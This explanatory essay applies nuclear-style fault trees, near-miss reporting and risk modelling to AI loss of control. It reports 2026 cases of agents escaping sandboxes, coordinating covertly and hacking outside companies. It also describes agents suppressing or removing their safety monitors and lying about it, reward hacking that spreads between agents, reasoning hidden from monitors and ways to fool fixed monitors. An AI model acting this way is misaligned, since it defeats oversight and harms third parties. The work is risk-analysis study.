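The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation found that a low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger of a major accident. A separate panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached the same conclusion about BP's US refineries. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, so a campaign to make people hold the handrail can lower them without fixing a faulty level gauge.

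The unit's own history contained better evidence. In most of its startups over the previous five years, the tower had reached abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, but nobody had investigated these startups as near misses. The same stack had also had eight serious releases of flammable material since 1994. An analyst could have put these events on an event tree, since each included several of the steps that later led to the explosion.

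The board recommended national indicators for process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. The American Petroleum Institute published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, in four tiers. The first tier covers the worst releases of hazardous material, and the second covers less serious ones. The third covers challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening or a process exceeding its safe limits. The fourth covers lapses in upkeep, such as overdue inspections and incomplete training. Companies publish their results for the first two tiers and use the others internally.

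This is still a triangle, but its layers all concern the same kind of accident, so a change near the bottom is more informative about the top. The denominator is weaker because the published rates divide releases by hours worked, so hiring more office staff lowers a refinery's rate even if it leaks as much as before.

Combining every kind of AI failure in one count repeats the mistake made at Texas City. Chatbots that give wrong answers and image generators that produce fake photographs do harm, but fixing them doesn't necessarily make an AI agent less likely to evade its developer's control.

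### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's wording and imposes a similar duty from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also includes a reporting duty, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with it.

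| Rules | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | One kind: a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Largely as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious security breaches count, including a model copying itself out; other near misses only as background to a serious incident |

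California's definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control for a week and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. That clause excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, and it depends on someone's judgement of whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A comparable aviation rule would have covered TWA 514 but probably not the United flight six weeks earlier.

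Some provisions of SB 53 partly make up for this. The largest developers must regularly give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and lets members of the public report incidents.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They also point out that the act covers developers based on the money and computing power spent on training, so it deals poorly with agents that other companies build on freely available models. The original developer cannot observe what those agents do. Because there is no agreed standard for what counts as an AI incident, two companies could also describe the same event differently or leave it out.

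The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review could not show whether those arrangements work, and it defines an AI incident as having some harmful consequence, so a near miss does not count as one.

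A United Nations panel on AI has called for a reporting system modeled on aviation's. Some parts of that system would transfer easily. A neutral body could receive reports from individual engineers, and regulators could agree not to punish honest mistakes that people promptly disclose. Anonymity would be harder because, with only a handful of leading AI developers, a detailed account of an unusual failure could easily identify the company even without its name.

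AI agents also differ from pilots as witnesses. A pilot who reports a mistake can usually explain what they thought the controller meant. An AI agent can also produce an explanation, but Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it achieves, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. However, a developer can record every command an agent issues, so investigators need not rely on its explanation.

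### The Loss of Control Observatory

There was no official collection of AI near misses, so researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for reports (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users intend. They also included related behaviour that had only one of these features, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

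Their software searched for posts that combined AI terms with words associated with scheming and that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. It then screened the posts, kept those whose evidence scored at least five out of nine, and merged duplicates. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts. None was catastrophic, but in some of them coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important data.

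The evidence varies in quality. A link to a conversation on the developer's own website is hard to fake, but a screenshot is easier to alter and may omit the user's request. People who post screenshots are also likely to choose the strangest behaviour they have seen. The collection is therefore good evidence that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but poor evidence of how common it is.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably explains only part of the increase. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a factor of about 2.9, which could reflect more agent runs, more incidents per run, or both. If people ran agents 2.9 times as often in March as in October, the agents had become no more likely to misbehave. The correction is rough, because the people who discuss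 scheming may not be the ones who run agents at work.

The project is now called the Loss of Control Observatory and has support from the UK government. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, including over 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. This total overlaps with the earlier 698, so the two can't be added together. The observatory uses "loss of control" to cover more than terminal failures. In one incident, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

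The observatory believes its figures are too low, and its count of events almost certainly is. It counts an incident only if someone notices it, recognises it as important and posts it on X, and most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers. But an undercount can still exaggerate an upward trend if people become more willing to post.

Developers could supply the missing denominator because they know how many runs their agents make. They could also estimate the share of incidents that users report by checking a random sample of runs. Suppose agents make ten million runs in a month and users report 300 incidents. If reviewers examine 20,000 random runs and find ten incidents, there were probably about 5,000 incidents that month, and users reported about 6% of them. With only ten cases in the sample, the true share could be from about 3% to 13%. Repeating the check each month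 would show whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or more reporting. A sample of this size would almost never contain the rarest and most dangerous events, so developers would still need reports for those.

### Late and disputed disclosures

Developers have begun to publish some incidents themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put OpenAI's total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. That cluster could reflect an especially bad spring, a more thorough search of those months or a delay in publishing later cases. Matias and Zhang describe how searching can change the count. After OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026, during a security test with inadequate safeguards, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

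In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic was also slow to detect and report a smaller case. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police objected to the two-month delay.

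Neither incident killed or injured anyone, so under the definitions above California probably would not have required a report of either unless the deception clause applied. Both still deserved prompt attention, because in each an agent acted on a real system that its developer had not meant it to affect. Determining how close such incidents came to something worse requires a separate analysis of the barriers that remained. A delay of two or three months is long when developers may release a new model in the meantime. The near miss before TWA 514 came only six weeks before the crash.

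Whether employees report near misses also depends on what they expect to happen to them if they do. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's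 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, but it can also use them as a pretext for acting against inconvenient staff. Other employees know little more than outsiders do, and some may keep a concern to themselves because they cannot tell which happened here. Aviation reduced that uncertainty by publishing the conditions for protection in advance and giving each reporter a dated receipt.

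## Drawing the routes by which an AI project could fail

To judge how close an AI incident came to disaster, analysts first have to decide what the disaster is and what else would have had to go wrong. Defining the disaster was easy for reactor analysts because core damage is a physical state that engineers can recognise, but AI researchers have not agreed on what counts as loss of control.

### Choosing the top event

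Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether people can get control back. The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act includes cases in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or turn off a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A third option is to count only a global catastrophe that follows the loss of control.

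| Event | Code of Practice, read broadly | International AI Safety Report | Catastrophe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and staff easily stop it | Failure | Possible precursor | Possible precursor |
| AI systems take over vital infrastructure, and nobody has a clear way to stop them | Failure | Failure | Precursor |
| Those systems cause a global catastrophe | Failure | Failure | Failure |

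The first event in the table has already happened, so on the broad reading analysts could count terminal failures directly and would hardly need precursors.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Code's drafters meant it so broadly. They propose a three-level scale. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example by causing extinction.

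The line between the first two levels is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Of those, eight were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations, though the researchers accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse.

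Cost is a poor guide to which deviations count as terminal failures. The scale is supposed to reflect both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. An AI system that copied itself to computers around the world and then did nothing would cost very little, although people might never regain control of it. For precursor analysis, it makes more sense to define the terminal failure by whether people can regain control. Under that definition, an incident that cost little and was easily contained can still be a precursor.

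### An early fault tree for AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum, two of the researchers who built the fault tree for accidental nuclear war, later drew one for AI. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), they chose the narrowest top event, a global catastrophe caused by an AI system much more intelligent than humans in all respects. They assumed for the analysis that humanity's loss of control would not be a catastrophe in itself.

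In this route, people build an AI system that can design better versions of itself. These versions become superintelligent, in a process called takeoff, and gain enough power to dominate the world. Catastrophe requires six conditions, three on each of the tree's two main branches.

| The AI system gains overwhelming power | It uses that power harmfully |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | People fail to make its goals safe |
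| People build a system that can start the process | It does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nobody can deter it |

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them blocks the route. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be one in 64. At 80% each, it would be about one in four. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a race between developers could both weaken containment and cut short the work on safe goals.

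The containment branch has two parts. Takeoff limits are meant to stop an AI system from improving itself into a superintelligence. Other measures, such as cutting the system off from the outside world, are meant to restrain a superintelligence that already exists. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either part fails, and in the next sentence that both must fail. If each part independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 19% under the first version and 1% under the second. The second seems right, since success in either part would keep the system from gaining overwhelming power.

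The goals branch of the tree lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before takeoff, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the system improves, and openness to correction. The gate is marked "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one measure would be enough or all four would be needed. If each measure has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is one in 10,000 if one measure is enough and 34% if all four are needed. More data on the individual measures would not settle which figure is right.

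The tree still helps to sort incidents. For example, it includes an escape method in which an AI system pretends to malfunction so that staff temporarily disable its containment. A real agent that did this would have completed part of the containment branch, while a chatbot that gave a wrong date would not fit anywhere on the tree. The tree also has no place for an agent that takes over its developer's computers without first becoming superintelligent, so anyone who counts that as a terminal failure would need to add branches.

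### From hazards to estimates

Later methods cover more kinds of failure and attach numbers to them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts with the AI system and works outwards to the harm it could do. An assessor gathers test results, technical documents and expert opinion, then goes through a checklist under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect.

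For each item on the checklist, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and considers what harm would become possible. The harm could come from the system succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something useful. The assessor then traces the route from the system to the harm and estimates its likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. A software tool combines the results into a report card. For example, to assess the risk that a system will gain unauthorised access to sensitive information, the assessor would list possible ways in and use security tests to see which work.

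This approach favors breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a sensible choice for finding precursors, because analysts can refine a rough estimate later but cannot score an event on a route they never considered.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a few representative scenarios into measurable parts. In its main application, cyberattacks, the inputs are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose indicators, such as an AI model's score on a hacking test, and ask experts how a given score would change each input. A simulation combines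 the estimates into a range for the total damage.

Suppose 50 groups each attempt a certain attack four times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If experts think a new model would let each group try six times a year and succeed 3% of the time, the expected damage rises to $9 million. With ranges for the inputs, the result would be a probability, such as "a 10% chance of more than $20 million in damage next year".

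Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control, but that is harder. Estimates for cyberattacks can start from records of past attacks, and attackers have fairly clear aims. For loss of control, the number of attempts would depend on how often agents try to escape their developer's control, which nobody can yet estimate well. A formula that the researchers quote from Wisakanto's framework multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. It has a similar gap, because a developer can lose control of an agent without anyone misusing it.

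In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) consider how regulators could use risk estimates. In one arrangement they describe, developers draw the scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each from tests, incidents and expert judgement. Independent experts audit the work, and a regulator compares the results with a preset limit before certifying a system for use.

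They also surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For a coding agent, a regulator might accept an estimate of how often it will damage files but demand proof that it cannot switch off its own monitoring. AI developers cannot yet give strong proof about a model's behaviour. They make a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers through training rather than designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to show that it will never do something.

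### Looking for unsafe interactions

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against both fault trees and scenario models because control might be lost gradually, without an initiating event or a broken part. There is also no agreed list of steps leading to loss of control and no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate.

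In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), for which Leveson co-wrote the handbook, an analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and looks for instructions that could be dangerous in some circumstances. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They used published safety policies, reports on AI models, laws and research as inputs.

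They first listed the losses to avoid, such as losing control of the company's code, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Then they drew the control structure, in which a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent can change the code. For each instruction, they considered how giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could lead to a hazard. They ended up with a list of unsafe instructions, possible causes and rules to prevent them, without probabilities.

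In one example, the safety team correctly decides to shut down an agent, but the order comes too late, even though everyone did their job and nothing broke. The alert may have waited in a queue, or the team may have needed approval. The researchers' model of current safeguards includes a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

An event tree can represent this problem too. The model of accidental nuclear war included the chance that officers would not resolve an alarm before leaders had to decide. But STPA makes analysts look for late or missing instructions that they might otherwise leave off the tree.

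The researchers also used a related technique, the functional resonance analysis method, to study how ordinary work could weaken safeguards. At the generic developer they studied, the same policies govern the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff might grant a few more exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and add no reviewers as agents write more code. Each change could be reasonable, but together they would weaken every barrier at once. This common cause has no single moment of failure, so a count of incidents could miss it. The number of exceptions and the amount of code per reviewer would be better leading indicators.

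Carlucci and colleagues found that the published policies give someone the authority to expand a model's use before an audit but do not identify anyone with the authority to restrict it. Companies may have such a person internally, but the researchers could not check this or rank their findings by importance, because only developers have the necessary data.

### Unfamiliar routes and changing models

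Analysts of AI risk have no equivalent of the Reactor Safety Study's short list of ways that fuel can overheat, so they can cover only some of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the risk. Analysts can still use such estimates to compare safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough.

A list of everything an agent can reach can partly substitute for the physics of fuel. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing where people use a system, which tools and connections it has, and what its permissions allow. An agent with no internet connection cannot copy itself out over the internet, whatever its goals. But the list is less reliable than physics, because a capable system might persuade someone to give it more access.

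AI systems also change faster than reactors. A developer may replace a model after a few months, and the monitoring may still be tuned to the old model when the new one arrives.

Under the updating rule for diesel generators, the estimate can depend heavily on how much weight the old tests get. Suppose a monitor missed five of 100 dangerous actions in tests with the old model and misses four of the first 20 with the new one. If the analyst gives the old tests full weight, the estimated miss rate is 9/120, or 7.5%. If the new model is so different that the analyst counts the old tests as only ten trials with 0.5 misses, the estimate is 4.5/30, or 15%. No formula determines the right weight, so the analyst has to judge how similar the two models are.

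### When agents fail together

A developer can have one AI agent check another's work, much as a reactor designer backs up one diesel generator with another. If both agents run the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Unlike a generator, one agent can also influence another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each was told not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

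Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 4% of agents that had seen only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen an accepted cheat. This dependence is far stronger than in the two-diesel example, where one diesel's failure raised the other's chance of failing from 3% to 7.7%.

Suppose four agents each have a 4% chance of cheating on any given problem. If they act independently, all four will cheat on about one problem in 400,000. But there is a 15% chance that at least one will cheat. If the other three then see the accepted cheat and each has a 94% chance of copying it, all four will cheat on about one problem in eight. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50,000.

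In one experiment, detecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer running the same model as the other agents approved only one of 172 cheats, so agents with the same model do not always share a blind spot. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem reached 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

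The effect also depends on the model and the instructions. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. With the OpenAI model, one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Analysts should therefore measure dependence for each model and setting rather than borrow a general figure, as they might for diesels.

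The results are good evidence that an analyst cannot simply multiply the failure rates of several agents that read one another's work, even though cheating on a programming test is very different from loss of control and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Safeguards that change the system's behaviour

An AI agent, unlike a diesel generator, might behave differently because an engineer is watching it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. An estimate of the monitor's reliability made before that training would have been wrong afterwards.

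An agent could also exploit a monitor that never changes. A monitor that misses one dangerous action in 100 will catch 99% of those taken by an agent that chooses them without regard to the monitor, but none from an agent that has learned which actions it misses and takes only those. A good record in normal operation is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent trying to avoid detection. To estimate how well it would do so, analysts need people or other AI systems to try to defeat it.

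STPA can include an agent that deliberately gives its controllers false information. The analysis of gradual drift is more limited because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent that planned its way around the safeguards.

### What 22 experts agreed on

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop on AI risk models with 22 experts. Several contributors had developed the methods described above, so their support for risk modelling is unsurprising, and the paper's list of unsolved problems is more informative.

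Participants broadly agreed that developers should design tests for specific risk scenarios instead of relying on general tests. They also generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when something important changes, such as when a much more capable AI model is released, and not only on fixed dates. A consensus was emerging that the field needs several risk models for different purposes. Two risk models might give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, and that answer may be all a decision-maker needs.

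The experts did not settle which kind of diagram suits which risk, how many scenarios are enough, or how detailed each should be. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and each pair may need its own estimate. The participants also disagreed about using language models in place of scarce human experts. Some wanted to test the idea, but an AI system's estimate of the danger from AI could share the flaws of the system under study.

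Validation was the hardest problem, because no catastrophe has occurred to check the models against and records of near misses are poor. The participants suggested testing parts of a model separately, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novices with one step of a cyberattack. Such tests are reasonable but, like the Reactor Safety Study's checks on single systems, they cannot reveal a route that the model leaves out.

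### Trees without probabilities

A tree can be useful before anyone trusts its numbers. Suppose an agent proposes a change to its developer's software that would weaken the monitoring of agents. The change goes through if an AI reviewer and a human reviewer both approve it. Let *A* and *H* stand for separate mistakes by the AI and human reviewers, and *E* for a misleading explanation from the agent that convinces them both. Then

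$$\text{approval} = (A + E)(H + E) = AH + E$$

This has the same form as the tree for two diesels that share one fuel tank. A single misleading explanation can defeat both reviewers, so they are not two independent barriers. Carlucci and colleagues identified this weakness in human review, because an engineer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm it. One remedy is for at least one reviewer to judge the code without seeing the explanation.

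The tree also helps staff decide what to report. If a misleading explanation fools the AI reviewer and the human rejects the change, the developer has had a near miss, even though the code never changed. Without the tree, staff might record it as a routine rejection or not record it at all.

A tree without numbers does not show how often misleading explanations defeat both reviewers, whether the danger is growing, or whether a second, blind review is worth the delay. A tidy diagram may also look complete when it is not. These are good reasons to add numbers where possible, but a developer can fix an obvious shared weakness in the meantime, especially if the fix takes little effort. The Lewis committee gave reactor analysts similar advice. To get its first numbers, an AI developer could slip known bad changes into the reviewers' work, with and without misleading explanations, and count how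 many they approve.

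## Scoring AI incidents by how close they came

Developers can also learn from real failures. During 2026, AI agents being tested or used internally repeatedly reached computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The largest incident began in May, while OpenAI was training new models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions and began leaving one another messages in a shared internal system. In early July their activity crashed that system. Staff closed the security holes they knew about and rebuilt the system, which incidentally deleted the messages.

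By 8 July, OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skills had set up a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. On 19 July a security alert led to the activity being found by staff, who began stopping the runs. Until then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

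OpenAI let outside researchers study the period from 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

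Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's computers and had said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open.

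| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | It recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
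| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Claude reviewed the suspicious transcripts, so the search could have missed some cases.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, was more worried by a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had allowed an agent to use the internet. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

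Some incidents became public only because outsiders found them. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

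*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI in October. Both began with ordinary programming jobs, and neither involved an attack. In the first, a researcher told an agent not to post messages on the company's chat system. The agent eventually applied this rule to safety alerts and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording but no longer alerted anyone. In the second, an agent copying code from another project removed the monitor from the copy. When the user asked whether it had done so, the agent said no.

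The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October. OpenAI did not give either incident its top severity rating, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched new work with monitoring switched off.

Nuclear analysts would score the October cases differently from the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was an accident sequence, so its score would be a conditional probability like the CCDP. The October cases resemble a diesel generator that is broken while the grid is working. Their score would depend on how long the monitoring was off, how often agents do something dangerous in that time, and how much more harm would follow without a working monitor.

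### The chance of escape over many attempts

An agent that fails at a task can try again, and each attempt is another chance to act outside its permitted scope. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models this process. An attempt ends the run if the agent completes the task as permitted, stops safely by giving up or asking a person for help, or escapes, meaning it has some effect outside that scope. Otherwise the run continues, up to a limit of *K* attempts.

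The chance of escape on attempt *t*, if the run has lasted that long, is

$$e_t = a_t\,b_t$$

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Training mostly affects *a*, while isolation and permissions mostly affect *b*. Halving either one halves *e*. If the environment blocks an attempt, the run continues and the agent may try again.

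Let *s* be the chance of completing the task on a given attempt, *g* the chance of stopping safely, and *d* the chance that a monitor ends the run. The total chance that the run ends on that attempt is *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*. The probability of an escape within *K* attempts is then

$$F_E(K) = e_1 + (1-h_1)\,e_2 + (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\,e_3 + \dots$$

The sum has one term for each of the *K* attempts, and the factors before each *e* give the chance that the run is still going when that attempt begins. If the chances are the same on every attempt, the formula simplifies to

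$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

Suppose that completion and escape each have a 1% chance per attempt, and that the agent never stops safely and no monitor intervenes. Then *h* is 0.02, and the chance of escape within ten attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 9.1% (Bouke gives 9.2%). If both chances are 10% per attempt, the chance of escape within ten attempts is 44.6%. Escape and completion are equally likely in both cases, but runs tend to end sooner in the second.

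The table adds two cases in which the task is impossible.

| Completion, per attempt | Safe stop, per attempt | Escape, per attempt | Escape within 10 attempts | Within 100 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 44.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 8.0% | 20% | 20% |

After ten attempts, three of the four cases look almost the same, with an escape rate of 8% to 10%. With no limit on attempts, their rates range from 20% to 100%. An agent with an impossible task and no way to stop will escape eventually, however small the chance per attempt. A short test that reports only the share of runs with an escape therefore gives little information about longer runs.

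The formula also gives the maximum number of attempts for any tolerable level of risk. In the first row, an agent could make five attempts before the chance of escape passed 5%. That limit holds only if the chances stay constant, but an agent that knows it is running out of attempts may take more risks.

When there are many agents, a small chance of escape for each one becomes a large chance that at least one escapes. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 70%. Agents that share discoveries aren't independent, though. Bouke treats the effect of sharing as something to measure, since it could change the chances of escape, completion and safe stopping.

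According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The ratio is per task rather than per attempt, so part of it may be due to agents spending longer on the tasks they could not finish.

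Giving a model an easy way to stop can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, whose work Bouke cites, gave an OpenAI model programming tasks with contradictory tests and found that it cheated on 54% of them. When it could flag a task for a person instead, it cheated on 9%. The ability to stop safely may not explain the whole drop, because offering a new option can also change how often a model considers cheating.

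### What incident reports and tests leave out

To check whether anyone records these quantities, Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The environment permitted an out-of-scope effect in 20 of the 22 incidents. In 19, an agent had a route to the internet, often from an environment meant to be isolated. Thirteen reports stated that the agent continued instead of stopping, and five did not mention stopping.

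The share of attempts that environments let through could be far lower than 20 in 22. Developers mostly report attempts that succeed, and the reports do not give the number that the environment blocked. If agents had made 10,000 other attempts and the environment had stopped every one, the list of incidents could look the same. The audit is better evidence about where the weaknesses were when something did go wrong.

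Evaluations could supply the missing counts, but most do not.

| What the evaluation recorded | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or broken task rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Everything needed to estimate the full process | 0 |

79 evaluations counted an agent that ran out of attempts as a failure. This mixes runs that were still going, and might have ended in an escape, with runs that were over. The evaluation with the most complete record released 840 runs and logged both blocked and successful attempts, but not safe stops.

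In another study in the audit, Yu, Carroll and Bentley did log blocked attempts. They found that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in 41%. A test that counted only successes would have missed half the runs in which the model tried.

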